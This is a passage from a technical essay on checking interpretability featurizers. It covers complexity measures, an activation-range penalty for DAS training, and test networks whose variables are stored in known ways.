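Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a concept that the model doesn't use. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the information needed to describe it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests similar measures for featurizers but notes that the debate over probes was never settled.

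Its own comparison of rotations with RevNets of one to eight layers is a version of the plot. The comparison showed that simpler featurizers became sufficient as the model learned the task, which a single score from the eight-layer RevNet would not have revealed. A benchmark could require such a series of scores without deciding how much complexity is acceptable.

A penalty on the number of parameters would not stop parasites. The linear map that Sutter and colleagues added to their rotation has only three adjustable numbers, while a full rotation of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations has over eight million. Yet adding this map turned a failure on the carry into a near-perfect score, because it lets the featurizer read in one direction and write in another.

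### Keeping activations in their normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* tried adding a penalty to the training of DAS. For each exchange, it takes the average activation $h^{*}$ of real inputs that have the values the edited activation should now have. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}+\epsilon\Big[\tfrac12\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h^{*}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(h_{\text{new}},h^{*})\Big],$$

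where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual loss and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

The paper also tested a version that applies the penalty only within the subspaces assigned to the variables, using artificial activations with two known features and ten classes. Training with this penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99%. The resulting featurizers also transferred better to classes left out of training, at least in this simple setting. Across runs, featurizers with a larger distance in training tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes ($R^2=0.73$).

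The penalty needs real examples of the intended combination, which benchmarks often lack. When an exchange in RAVEL changes Paris's continent to Asia but keeps its language, there may be no real city whose activations could serve as the target. A strict range check could then reject a correct exchange because the combination is unusual.

Range checks also don't rule out the featurizer in the theorem. Step 5 of the proof lets us choose an activation extremely close to the one from a real prompt with the desired answer. The edited activation would then look normal, even though the featurizer had selected it from a lookup table. Parasites can pass these checks for a similar reason. Sutter and colleagues point out that the edited activation may fall in a region that the model's activations naturally reach on other inputs.

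### Networks with a known encoding

The most direct way to check a featurizer is to run it on networks where the right answer is known. It should score highly if the network stores the variable in the way the featurizer assumes, and poorly if the variable is absent or does not affect the output. The test needs networks of the second kind because a featurizer that always scores highly would pass without them.

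Researchers have tried parts of this test. The artificial activations with two known features are one example, and the network trained on them reads those features. Csordás and colleagues came closer to the full test with recurrent networks that could not use an onion representation. The onion intervention did worse on these than on ordinary networks, but still succeeded fairly often.

The enlarged model with the idle gender neuron would also make a good test. Its builder knows that the neuron has no effect on the output, so any featurizer that uses it to change the verb has found a variable the model itself does not use. One could test a nonlinear featurizer in the same way by storing a variable at a known angle or radius in a small network, then disconnecting it in a second copy without erasing it. If a method found the variable only in the first copy, its reports of nonlinear variables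 in a language model would be more credible. How much more would depend on how closely the small network resembles the language model.
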